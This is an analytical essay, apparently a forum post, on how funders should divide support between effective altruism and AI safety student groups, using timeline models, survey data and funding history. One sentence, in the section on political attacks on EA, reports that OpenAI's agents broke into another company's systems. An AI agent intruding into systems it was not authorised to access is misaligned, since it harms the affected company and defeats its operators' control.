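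Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected that making less cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. He also thought it would make organisers' conversations harder. An organiser would have to say that the club's principles supported paying her, but that its funder had compromised because people found it weird. Habryka guessed that this would lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had, because people trust those who stick to their principles.

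Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the argument was circular. If a stipend drives students away, that is one of its effects, and a funder who counts it hasn't abandoned cost-effectiveness. Habryka answered that this reasoning could also justify misdescribing EA's principles whenever doing so led people to act better. He said the supposed benefit in this case depended on students not understanding cost-effectiveness, which the club wanted to teach them.

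Another commenter, David T, doubted that the stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organisers may do more work than volunteers, but not enough more to justify the cost, and if being paid makes an organiser's altruism less convincing, she is worse at the main part of her job.

Rose published Open Philanthropy's reasons, which weakens Habryka's objection. But few students at a club's first meeting will have read Rose's post, so the organiser may have to give the awkward explanation anyway. A third commenter, Jason, suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need and capping them at normal campus wages. This would keep organising open to students who can't afford to work for free, and would probably look less strange, since plenty of students have campus jobs.

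The decision applied to AI safety groups as well as EA groups. Jeyapragasan had argued in 2023 that salaries, offices and large venues are easier to defend when a group doesn't act in the name of altruism. Rose didn't report separate results for the two kinds of group, so we can't tell from his post whether that's true. But Open Philanthropy evidently didn't think the difference was big enough to keep paying undergraduates who ran AI safety groups.

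### EA as a political target

In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and his officials attacked EA by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, argued that groups linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted regulation that would hold America back. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to portray effective altruists as the enemy.

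EA is easy to attack. Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) cited a 2024 survey of the community in which 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. She thought opponents of regulation were using culture-war attacks on EA to discredit much broader worries about AI before those worries led to legislation. The Economist's leader similarly said critics found it easier to attack the nerds than to answer their arguments.

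The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reported that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the campaign began. That doesn't show that the campaign backfired, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July, which gave people a good reason to worry whatever they thought of EA.

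Policy also depends on access to officials, and an AI policy group that can't get a meeting has a serious problem even if most voters agree with it. Months before the memo, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

It's less clear that dropping EA would solve this problem. The administration worries that slowing AI would help China and hurt the stock market, and it would still worry if every AI safety group had started without EA. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) quoted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, comparing AI safety itself to Marxism-Leninism. He argued that in both, a small enlightened group claims the right to restrict everyone else for their own good.

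Not all the critics are Republicans. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that EAs' beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that what they said about AI safety was "also bullshit". Separating AI safety from EA would protect it from the jokes about shrimp, but people who expect to lose money or power from regulation would still oppose it.

### AI safety groups with EA donors

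Separation can also harm a reputation, because it can look like concealment. Anthropic has been trying to distance itself from EA. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher there, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said he isn't a member of the EA movement.

That didn't keep the Amodeis out of the memo, and their connections to EA are easy to find. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* noted that Karnofsky was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to Daniela, and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic. Time had also found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. People can have friends and investors in a movement without belonging to it, so the Amodeis may be describing their own views accurately. But readers who learn of the ties after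 hearing the denials may well feel misled.

AI safety nonprofits face the same suspicion. In September 2026, DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* described how right-wing writers had repeatedly traced the funding of groups calling for a slowdown, including METR, to EA. The following month, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleged a premeditated campaign. The article examined two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI, that had supported an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies.

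The connections the article listed varied widely. Encode AI had received money from two funders that the paper linked to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and prominent donor in EA circles. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an EA Global conference in 2016 and had an EA Forum account, which anyone can open. Shared funders and old conference talks show that people know each other and probably agree about a lot, but not that anyone planned the letter in secret. Still, the article could present public information as a discovery because most readers hadn't heard it from the groups themselves.

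Student groups will probably attract this attention too. *What Is Effective Altruism*, from the hostile newsletter Dossier, calls EA a "secular cult" and says its followers often first encounter it while studying science or engineering at university. An AI safety reading group that offers free dinners and doesn't disclose its donor would fit that description well.

A group could avoid much of this by saying on its website who funds it and whether its organisers are involved in EA. It could add that members don't need to be, which is accurate if most of them have no interest in EA. Some students would leave after reading this, but they might leave angrier if they found out a year later. A funder could make disclosure a condition of its grants and test whether it puts students off by randomly choosing which prospective applicants see the funding statement before they apply and which see it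 only after they are accepted. If few drop out in either case, withholding the statement has little benefit.

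## How timelines change the choice

"Timelines" are estimates of how long we have before AI transforms the world. A recruit can only help through work she does before the outcome of that transformation is settled. If it is settled in 2030, someone who starts useful work in 2028 has two years to contribute, but even a very able person who needs until 2032 has none. Reputations also take years to build or repair, so a funder who expects powerful AI soon may doubt that there is time for either.

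In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Koehler argued that shorter timelines, if justified, are a strong reason to move money towards AI safety, because she expected building EA in general to take longer to produce results. But this argument only favours fields relevant to AI, so expecting AGI by 2030 is no reason to set up a separate recruiting programme for farm animal welfare.

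When AGI will arrive is a separate question from whether AI is the most important cause. A funder can be 95% sure that AI matters most and still think AGI is 25 years away, which leaves plenty of time to meet someone through a general EA group and for her to train. 80,000 Hours chose to focus on AI in 2025 in large part because AGI could arrive within a few years.

### Why EA looks better if AI is far off

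In a July 2023 comment on Koehler's post, MacAskill said he thought a movement specific to AI safety looks more compelling if transformative AI is less than about ten years away, and that EA looks comparatively better if transformative AI is more than thirty years away.

He had moved a lot towards expecting such AI within a decade, but he still wanted to put significant probability on long timelines. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that even "weakly general" AI would not arrive until after 2050, and about a 20% chance that superintelligence would take more than 30 further years. Regulation or a bottleneck that nobody had modelled could slow progress. Making AI systems safe might also be easy, in which case the most important questions would be about what happens after AGI.

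MacAskill expected that over thirty years the best thing to work on would change, and that EA's recommendations would change with it. The skills that will be useful that far ahead are also hard to predict, which favours a movement open to many kinds of people. EA recruits may also recruit others, so the effects of early spending could compound. MacAskill began to quantify this compounding but ran out of time, and wasn't certain what the result would be.

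He and Mia Taylor later supplied part of the calculation in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note. They put the EA community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year and thought a similar pace for another 10 or 20 years was not implausible, though the movement could also fizzle out or drift from its values. Those rates would multiply a community by 1.6 to 3.1 over five years and by 7 to 87 over twenty, though a factor of 87 is hard to believe.

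Members of AI safety groups recruit people too, so compounding favours EA only if EA grows faster. Suppose a grant to an AI safety group brings in 2.5 times as many AI safety workers as the same grant to an EA group. If the EA group's contribution then grows by 15% a year and the AI safety group's by 10%, the EA group catches up after about 21 years. The EA group never catches up if both contributions grow at the same rate.

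EA may well be growing more slowly than AI safety. If the "few dozen" people working full time on AI risk in 2017 were about 50, and the field now includes at least the nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni, it has grown by around 40% a year. That rate can't last for decades, and EA groups recruited some of those people, but it still makes compounding growth a weak reason to prefer EA.

MacAskill suggested that people might focus on both short and fairly long timelines and pay less attention to those in between. If AI comes soon, each person working on the problem counts for more because few people will have worked on it, whereas a later arrival gives EA time to grow and adapt. Some people could work on AI for ten years and then switch, or some could work only on AI while others build EA in general.

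### The eighteen-year-old

MacAskill ended his comment by discussing student groups. He thought an 18-year-old, unless truly exceptional, would need at least five years before she could contribute meaningfully to AI safety. If an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, is most likely in the next ten years, she would not be ready for at least the first half of that period.

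The delay before students can contribute counts less against EA groups, even though their members are just as young. Students will do most of their work in futures where AI takes a long time to arrive, and MacAskill thinks EA's breadth and growth matter most in those futures. A funder choosing between campus programmes should therefore choose as if AI were further away than they believe.

Chris Leong replied that five years might be right for technical work but was less true of organising a petition or gathering support for a protest. If he's right, the delay depends on what a group prepares its members to do. Members of an AI safety group that teaches political organising could start contributing within a term, while members of one that teaches machine learning would take longer.

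Ben West objected to a different step. He expected the world to become stranger and change faster if AI comes soon, which would make adaptable people more valuable. In his deliberately exaggerated example, society's values become permanently fixed one year after the first sentient language model appears. EA could get people to drop what they were doing and work on digital sentience during that year. Given a hundred years, digital sentience would probably become an established field without EA's help. West granted that more resources should probably go to AI safety if timelines are short, but he found it plausible that EA would still be more useful in that case.

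His example depends on capable people who are already trained when the year begins. It is therefore a good reason to keep the existing EA community in touch, for instance through conferences, but a weaker reason to recruit students who will still be studying when the year ends.

Another commenter, JP Addison, gave a further reason to care about long timelines. Slowing AI down had recently begun to look possible, and a world that did so would presumably find it easier to take on the extra burden of making AI safe. Work aimed at such a world therefore has a better chance of success.

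MacAskill concluded in 2023 that rapid progress in AI justified a significant shift of effort from EA to AI, but he didn't know whether EA would shift too little or too much. By 2025 he thought the shift on campuses had gone too far.

### The cost of a slow start

A simple model shows how much a delay matters. Assume that the decisive event has the same chance of happening every year, and call the median wait *m* years, so that there is a 50% chance it happens within *m* years. Then:

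chance that the event hasn't happened after *t* years = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

A recruit's expected useful work is the sum of these chances over every year from when she becomes useful until she retires. The table compares a recruit who becomes useful after one year with one who becomes useful after five. Each would then work for 40 years if the event never came. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Median wait for the decisive event | Expected years of work, useful after one year | Expected years of work, useful after five years | Ratio |
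| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 years | 7.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 24 years | 23.0 | 20.5 | 1.1 |

The fast recruit is worth 2^(4/*m*) times as much as the slow one, where *m* is the median wait in years and 4 is the difference in delay. With a median wait of two years, the slow recruit is worth a quarter as much as the fast one, but with a median of 24 years the difference is small enough to ignore.

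These ratios multiply the thresholds for careers changed per dollar. An EA programme that sends 40% of its recruits into AI safety has a threshold of 2.5. If its recruits take four years longer to become useful, the threshold rises to 10 with a two-year median, about 4 with a six-year median and 2.8 with a 24-year median.

Nobody has measured the difference in delay between the two kinds of outreach, and the four-year gap used here is invented. An EA course does spend its first weeks on other subjects, and its members may take a year or two to settle on AI. If the real gap is one year, the ratios fall to 1.41, 1.12 and 1.03. If both kinds of recruit are equally slow, timelines reduce the value of both programmes by the same proportion, so they don't affect this part of the choice.

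In the same model, shorter timelines raise the value of programmes that only speed people up. The six months that Catherine Brewer thinks she gained at Oxford are a tiny part of a 40-year career, but starting six months earlier adds 19% to a recruit's expected useful work with a two-year median, and 6% with a six-year median. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal he would probably have entered the field eventually, but that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster.

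### How soon people start useful work

A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked Bergal whether timelines should make people prefer direct work to recruiting. She thought they counted somewhat against work with much younger people, such as high-school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved, so most capacity building still looked very good to her, even on very short timelines. Another commenter said some high-school students were that fast too.

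Bergal sees many careers as a grantmaker, so her impression is some evidence. But a funder can't infer how long the typical recruit takes from a few fast starters, and she gave no figure for the share who are useful within a year. If a tenth of a group's members are useful within a year and the rest need five, a funder with a two-year timeline gets most of the benefit from that tenth.

The careers she collected vary widely. Max Nadeau met a Redwood researcher at a retreat, got three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp, and became a teaching assistant there. He had expected to stay in the Bay Area for three days but stayed for six weeks, and the job turned into an internship. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015 and started AI safety research on the side in 2022. Neel Nanda came across EA at 14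 and spent a year on AI safety internships after finishing his degree in 2020. He thinks his first internship had little impact, but the year convinced him that he had realistic job options.

Ryan Kidd rediscovered the idea of near-term AGI through EA around 2020 and was co-leading MATS by late 2022. He came through an EA group and moved into AI safety work faster than Hobbhahn, who started with a book about AI. But Kidd was already doing a physics doctorate, whereas Hobbhahn was a first-year student. The stage people have reached may affect their speed more than the kind of outreach they meet, so a funder who needs results soon might do better by choosing older participants than by choosing AI safety over EA.

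How long someone takes to enter the field also depends on when you start counting. Nanda looks very slow if you count from age 14, but he took perhaps two years after a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge. That call persuaded him to stop trying to be certain and start gathering information. A programme could record when each participant first came to an event and when they first took a full-time job in the field. It would also have to track participants who haven't found a job yet, because averaging only those who have would underestimate how long it takes.

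Capacity building takes time to set up and produce results, so one commenter wanted it to start as soon as possible, before the expected money from Anthropic donors arrives. An established EA group therefore has an advantage over an AI safety group that doesn't exist yet, but not at universities that already have both.

### When AI systems do the research

Even people who learn quickly may be ready too late to contribute if AI systems improve faster than they do. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that about half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028 and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

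Habryka replied that very little of the impact of people working in AI safety comes from their research. He thought most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and how to reduce the risk, and that another large part could come from building tools that help nations, companies or politicians coordinate. He also said that most current alignment research is useless, like most work in any field, but that his view of where impact comes from doesn't depend on this.

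Another reply doubted the prediction even for researchers. It argued that capacity building attracts the smartest people, who will use AI models to improve their work. It also argued that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to contribute, especially when models can fill gaps in their knowledge.

The original commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. But the commenter argued that newcomers who can't help with research may get fewer opportunities, because potential mentors gain nothing from working with them. An AI system may also be able to do the job of someone who knows little about AI safety, the commenter added, even if that job is managing other AI systems. Habryka didn't see why this would stop anyone from talking to policymakers or writing well about the risks. He would consider it a benefit if recruitment now produced fewer employees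 for AI companies.

Suppose the commenter is right and half of all new researchers contribute nothing. The programme that sends a larger share of its people into research then loses more. If 80% of an AI safety programme's recruits become researchers, its average recruit is worth 60% as much as before. If only 40% of the people an EA programme sends into AI safety become researchers, they are worth 80% as much as before on average. The EA programme's threshold then falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. These shares are invented, but EA groups plausibly attract more generalists. An AI safety group could get the same benefit by recruiting more people for policy and communications.

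### Forecasts from 2028 to 2050

Published forecasts cover the whole range in the table. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published new estimates of when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

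In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. They put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so their median without that assumption must be somewhat later. On Metaculus, the median in July 2026 for the first general AI system was October 2032. The median on the question about weakly general AI, which MacAskill had cited three years earlier, was August 2028.

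As of October 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is roughly two years away and Lifland's is four, while Metaculus's median for general AI is six years away and the experts' median for AGI is 24. If each date marked the decisive event, a four-year delay would divide a recruit's expected work by about 4, 2, 1.6 and 1.1, respectively.

But these people are forecasting different things. A company might replace its programmers years before anyone loses the ability to influence how AI turns out. The institute's definition of AGI is much more demanding. It requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the outcome could be decided before any system does that. So the 22-year gap comes partly from definitions and partly from real disagreement. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert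 is substantially underestimating progress.

Individual forecasters are also less certain than a single median date suggests. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but according to the figures in Toby Ord's *Broad timelines*, his forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% after that third term ends in January 2037.

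Ord recommends planning for the full range of possible AI timelines. Projects that take years, such as founding organisations or building movements, keep most of their value if they have a good chance of finishing in time. On his own timelines, a book he might write has a 20% chance of appearing too late, so it would keep 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to EA groups, which also take years to build.

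A funder who gives equal weight to medians of two, six and 24 years can average the rows of the table. On average, the recruit who is useful after one year does 10.9 years of expected work and the one who is useful after five does 8.6, a ratio of only 1.3. The 24-year timeline dominates the average because it contains most of the working years.

However, a year of work may be worth more if AI comes soon. A commenter on *Broad timelines* thought most people should focus on short timelines because the problem is more neglected now, the risk is higher and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If a year of work counts ten times as much in the two-year row, and three times as much in the six-year row, as it does in the 24-year row, the ratio rises to 1.7.

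In a Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor reached a different conclusion for funders after comparing worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because they thought a sudden arrival made extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. MacAskill and Taylor called some of their inputs illegible guesses.

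They thought experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly clear this bar, since these people can start work immediately. They were less convinced that funders could, because there is little time before 2027 to turn money into trained people and working organisations. They advised funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. They thought outreach to high-school and college students was much less valuable in the 2027 case than in the other two. For problems other than takeover, such as making sure a good society follows, they tentatively favoured planning for dates like 2045. MacAskill wants EA groups to cover these problems.

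The commenter on *Broad timelines* also argued for planning around early dates because work aimed at short timelines tends to stay useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives early. The same applies to recruits, since someone who is ready in one year can still be working in 2045, whereas someone who needs five years can't help in 2028. For the same money and equally good people, the faster programme is the better buy on any timeline. A funder would have to check which programme is faster at each university.

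## Whether the two programmes help or weaken each other

Comparing the speed or cost of two programmes at one university assumes that each would do as well without the other. If EA groups train the people who go on to run AI safety groups, the programmes are complements, and cutting the EA group also weakens the AI safety group. If both depend on the same few organisers and students, they are substitutes, and paying for a second group mostly moves people from one group to the other.

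Suppose an AI safety group has four organisers who each serve for two years, so two leave every year. One replacement comes from the EA group and the other from the AI safety group's own members. If the funder closes the EA group, the AI safety group has three organisers a year later and two the year after. If each organiser brings two people a year into the field, the closure eventually means four fewer recruits a year. The EA group's results would not have included those recruits, and a funder who checked after one year would see only half the loss.

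Suppose instead that the campus has only four good organisers, and any group needs three to run well. A funder who pays for two groups will probably get two weak programmes instead of one good one. The groups can also compete for students. If 30 of the 40 students who join a new AI safety group would otherwise have joined the EA group, the new group adds only ten to the total number of students reached.

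### What to look for on a campus with both

The two hypotheses predict different things when one group changes:

| What happens | If EA groups feed AI safety groups | If the groups compete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI safety group opens | The EA group keeps most of its organisers and members | The EA group loses organisers and members |
| The EA group closes | The AI safety group has trouble replacing organisers a year or two later | The AI safety group soon gains organisers and members |
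| The EA group gets more money | More AI safety organisers appear after a delay | The AI safety group finds it harder to recruit |

Both could be true at once, since an EA group can take a good organiser this year and train two for next year.

Overlap in attendance is poor evidence of whether the two programmes help or weaken each other. The low overlap that a commenter on Jeyapragasan's post saw at Carnegie Mellon does not rule out competition, because there would also be little overlap if students who used to choose the EA group now chose AI safety instead. The EA group could also be helping the AI safety group without much overlap. If one EA member a year left to run the AI safety group, the overlap would hardly change, but that person might keep the group going. Comparing the EA group's sign-ups before and after the AI safety group opened would be more informative.

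Many AI safety groups split off from EA groups and then became more independent. *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), which collected the opinions of organisers from 13 AI safety groups, put the number of such groups at about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. EA groups therefore helped start AI safety groups, but an established group with its own graduates may no longer need an EA group. Still, the organisers found succession a significant challenge, so having people nearby who have already run a student group would probably help.

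McCurdy suggested that an EA organiser may also meet someone better suited to start an AI safety group. She thought an excellent EA group could plausibly produce more AI safety people than a mediocre AI safety group, though she wasn't sure there was enough evidence for this.

The main worry about competition is that EA and AI safety groups will draw on the same organisers. Gledhill wrote that if all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other would become irrelevant or cease to exist. Some universities used to have groups devoted to 80,000 Hours or to Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. According to McCurdy, EA groups crowded out almost all of them. She doesn't report whether fewer students changed careers or took the pledge as a result. This precedent may not apply to AI safety groups, which probably have less in common with EA groups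 than the earlier groups did.

How much the two programmes compete for organisers depends on whether the same people could run either. One commenter on *Why EA Community building* thought far more people are suited to EA organising than to anything specific to AI safety. McCurdy also thought some great EA organisers would do badly in an AI safety group, because the job requires knowledge of the subject and real interest in it. If so, closing an EA group frees few people to run AI safety groups. But she pointed out that much of the work, such as collecting email addresses and sending things out on time, requires no knowledge of AI, so the groups can compete for people who do that work well.

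### Ways of sharing a campus

Gledhill advised EA groups to change whom they target if an AI safety group operates in the same area. Suppose a machine learning student has a 60% chance of joining the AI safety group without help, while an economics student has a 10% chance. If they would do equally useful work on AI, the EA group adds more than twice as much by recruiting the economics student (0.9 of a recruit instead of 0.4). He also wanted EA groups to spend less time on socials and more on courses and discussions, and to share data and lessons with AI safety groups.

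McCurdy described a continuum on which an organiser can move towards AI safety without giving up EA. On campuses with both groups, she pictured the AI safety group having part-time or full-time staff who train students and work with professors. The EA group would focus on a smaller number of people who care deeply about doing good, and would stay in touch with those who had gone into AI, in case they later changed their minds about priorities. Elsewhere, organisers would keep starting EA groups. She called this an extremely rough guess and gave no results from campuses that had tried it.

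Some AI safety groups have shared organisers or events with EA groups, but many organisers are wary of doing so. At a workshop in August 2024, about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims. Nine disagreed with the claim that co-hosting socials or coworking sessions with the campus EA club was fine, and 3.5 agreed (apparently someone cast half a vote). Everyone who voted favoured collaborating with a general AI club, and the vote was 8 to 0.5 in favour of collaborating with an AI ethics club. The questions differed slightly, since only the EA one was about socials.

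*AI Safety University Organizing* reports that organisers worried that EA would put off students curious about AI safety, and that AI safety would put off students interested in EA. They also worried about EA's reputation. Others thought working together motivated people, especially where the groups shared organisers. One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events and otherwise let the groups develop separately. If students do avoid one group because of the other, the groups have partly different audiences, which is a reason to fund both but keep them apart.

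### People who work on other causes

AI safety money can also weaken EA outreach by changing who wants to be part of the EA community. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes (2023) asked whether the EA community should keep growing the AI safety field or become distinct from it. He tentatively preferred that AI safety grow among AI researchers, and that EA grow in other causes and as a movement of its own.

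A commenter on his post worried that people in global health could easily leave EA. EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, about 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health worldwide. Someone in global health who finds EA too focused on AI therefore has many other places to do that work.

A conference that loses a few dozen global health attendees may also lose others who would have come to meet them. Another commenter applied for a first EA Global only after asking the organisers whether enough people there would work on global health. The organisers estimated about 10% of attendees at the Boston conference, which the commenter took to mean 100 to 150 people. That was enough, but the commenter would have started to doubt whether the trip was worthwhile if there had been half as many.

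Some people may switch causes instead of leaving. A third commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* pointed out that someone struggling to find a job might move into AI because it has funding, without being convinced that it matters most. A funder would count this as a career change, but the person might leave the field when the funding ends.

How funders measure success can add to the pressure. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* discusses the claim that, to some degree, AI career changes were always the main measure of success for EA community-building programmes. It objects that organisers arguably wanted people to do the most good, all things considered. A student who joined a group to work on malaria might reasonably feel misled if she learned that the group's funder had mainly hoped she would switch to AI.

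EA could lose people who are drawn to other causes if it focuses more on AI. A critic of 80,000 Hours' move towards AI cited the EA Survey for the claim that about 30% of EAs wouldn't have got involved if EA hadn't focused on their top cause. The figure comes from a supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24, in which roughly 600 people were asked whether they would have got involved if the community hadn't been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Of those who answered, 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have, and 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would.

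The claim is roughly right, but it doesn't mean that 30% would leave if EA put more emphasis on AI. Respondents were asked about a community that hardly worked on their cause at all, and the 31.5% may include people who came for AI. Only people who had joined were asked, so the figure leaves out anyone who stayed away because EA neglected their cause, and it could understate how many recruits a narrower movement would lose.

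There is some evidence of people drifting away. According to Longterm Wiki, 39% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey from the same winter said they had become less engaged over the past year. The complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk, but also poor leadership and a lack of diversity, and the FTX collapse was still recent.

Later data don't show a mass departure. Pedersen and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that AI risk and global health tied as the highest-rated causes among about 1,850 respondents, and that support for animal welfare had risen. Respondents would give about 37% of EA's resources to near-term work for people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term work for animals. However, about 3,000 people answered the equivalent questions in 2022. The drop may have nothing to do with AI, but the survey can't show who left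 because it only covers people who stayed.

Highly engaged respondents gave 29.6% of resources to near-term work for people, while less engaged respondents gave 45.8%. AI-heavy programming may be keeping global health supporters less engaged. But people may also change their priorities as they become more engaged, and the 2022 survey had already found a similar gap.

If global health supporters leave, a funder interested only in AI loses some people who might have switched to AI later. It may also lose other funders who would have helped pay for the groups.

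### Who pays for people that every cause can recruit

An EA group resembles what economists call a public good. Once one funder has paid for it, other causes can recruit its members for free, so each funder has a reason to let someone else pay.

Suppose three funders, each interested in one cause, have $100 each. Spending $100 on outreach dedicated to a cause brings that cause 100 units of labour. Spending it on EA groups brings each of the three causes 40 units, which is within the 30% to 90% range that people who work on EA outreach have guessed. The results are:

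| What the funders pay for | AI safety | Global health | Animal welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each pays for its own outreach | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All three pay for EA groups | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| AI safety funder pays for its own, the others for EA groups | 180 | 80 | 80 |

All three do better by paying for EA groups together than by working separately. But the AI safety funder does better still by leaving while the others stay. They then get 80 units each and could get 100 on their own, so they leave too, and everyone ends up with 100. (If EA groups brought each cause only 30 units, joint funding would yield 90, and separate outreach would be better anyway.)

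In practice, the funders' budgets are very unequal. By one account from inside the movement, AI safety money has roughly subsidised general EA work, while other causes benefited without paying. A large AI safety funder may not want to continue this. If it has $400 and the others still have $100 each, putting everything into EA groups gives AI safety 240 units, compared with the 400 it could buy alone.

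The large funder could instead offer $100 for EA groups if each of the other two funders also gives $100, and spend its remaining $300 on AI safety outreach. AI safety then gets 420 units and the other causes get 120 each, so all three do better than they would alone. The condition also removes the temptation to leave, because the large funder withdraws its $100 if either of the others does.

An AI safety funder may have reasons to pay for broad EA outreach even if nobody else does. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, a memo by an 80,000 Hours staff member, argues that encouraging people to get involved in EA is itself valuable for making AGI go well, and that other AI-focused organisations should possibly do it too. Diminishing returns are also a reason to fund a limited amount of outreach. The first EA group at a university finds the people who respond especially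 well to general ideas about doing good, so a funder interested only in AI might pay for that group but not for a second or third organiser.

Funders who agree to share the cost still have to agree on what kind of programme to fund. One more student may be worth much more to AI safety than to global health, which already has a large workforce. AI safety funders might then want catered conferences and paid organisers, while global health funders would be happy with volunteers and pizza. Giving everyone the same version means overspending on global health if it is the expensive one, or underspending on AI safety if it is the cheap one.

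Organisers could treat people differently depending on their cause, for example by charging some less for a conference ticket or setting a lower admissions bar for them. That would show students which skills are scarce, but it would also tempt them to lie about what they want to work on. If a conference admitted the top 30% of AI safety applicants but only the top 5% of animal advocates, many capable animal advocates would resent it.

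These conflicts underlie a more sceptical view of EA outreach. *A Public Choice Take on Effective Altruism* applies public choice theory, which studies how people's own interests shape what institutions do. According to a summary on the EA Forum, it argues that people who have built careers and organisations around one cause find it hard to stay neutral between causes. One could conclude that EA has too many stakeholders with competing interests to be worth the effort, and that a funder should simply run good AI safety programmes. The post proposes that EA concentrate on raising and allocating money and rely more on markets for labour. If that worked, funders would need less outreach of either kind, though AI safety organisations have had trouble hiring people from outside the field.

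There is some evidence of conflicting interests. In *Update on cause area focus working group* (August 2023), three of eight respondents agreed that cause-specific conferences should replace EA Global, and five disagreed. But seven of the eight agreed on avoiding big media campaigns about EA.

Single-cause groups have competing stakeholders too. One animal advocate said that other activists often attacked a group promoting cultivated meat (grown from animal cells) for not being vegan, but were much more lenient towards organisations that didn't call themselves animal organisations. An AI safety group could face similar fights between supporters of a pause and students who want jobs at AI companies. A funder who moved money from EA to AI safety would avoid arguments about shrimp and malaria, but would still have to deal with disagreements within AI safety.

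## What funders and organisations did, 2022 to 2026

Until the end of 2024, students running EA or AI safety groups could apply to the same funder, Open Philanthropy. It started its fellowship for university organisers in mid-2022, taking over from a similar programme at CEA. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* puts its grants for 2022 to 2024 at about $6.8 million across more than 100 places, including Harvard and Hanoi, an average of less than $68,000 per place over the three years. Most entries on the list give only the name of a university, so outsiders can't work out how much went to each kind of group.

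### Separate funders for student groups

In December 2024 Open Philanthropy split the programme. Rose announced that EA groups would have to apply to CEA from January, while AI safety groups could keep applying to Open Philanthropy. Undergraduate stipends ended for both kinds of group.

Rose handed the EA groups to CEA because he thought it could support them better. Student groups take an unusual amount of a grantmaker's attention, and his team was working in more areas than in 2022. CEA already mentored organisers and ran retreats for them, so its staff knew the groups better than a grantmaker reading applications. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the programme but wasn't set up to be an excellent one.

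Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner, also wanted to focus on fewer strategies that took less effort. Rose called the connection indirect and said Good Ventures wasn't withdrawing from EA student groups. Its withdrawals from other areas included research on whether digital minds matter morally, one of the neglected subjects MacAskill wants more people to work on.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the university programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it generally wanted other organisations to handle its small grants, but hadn't previously had a clear candidate to take the AI safety groups. Kairos merged the work with its own mentoring scheme. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, it promised organisers more tailored support than Open Philanthropy had been able to give.

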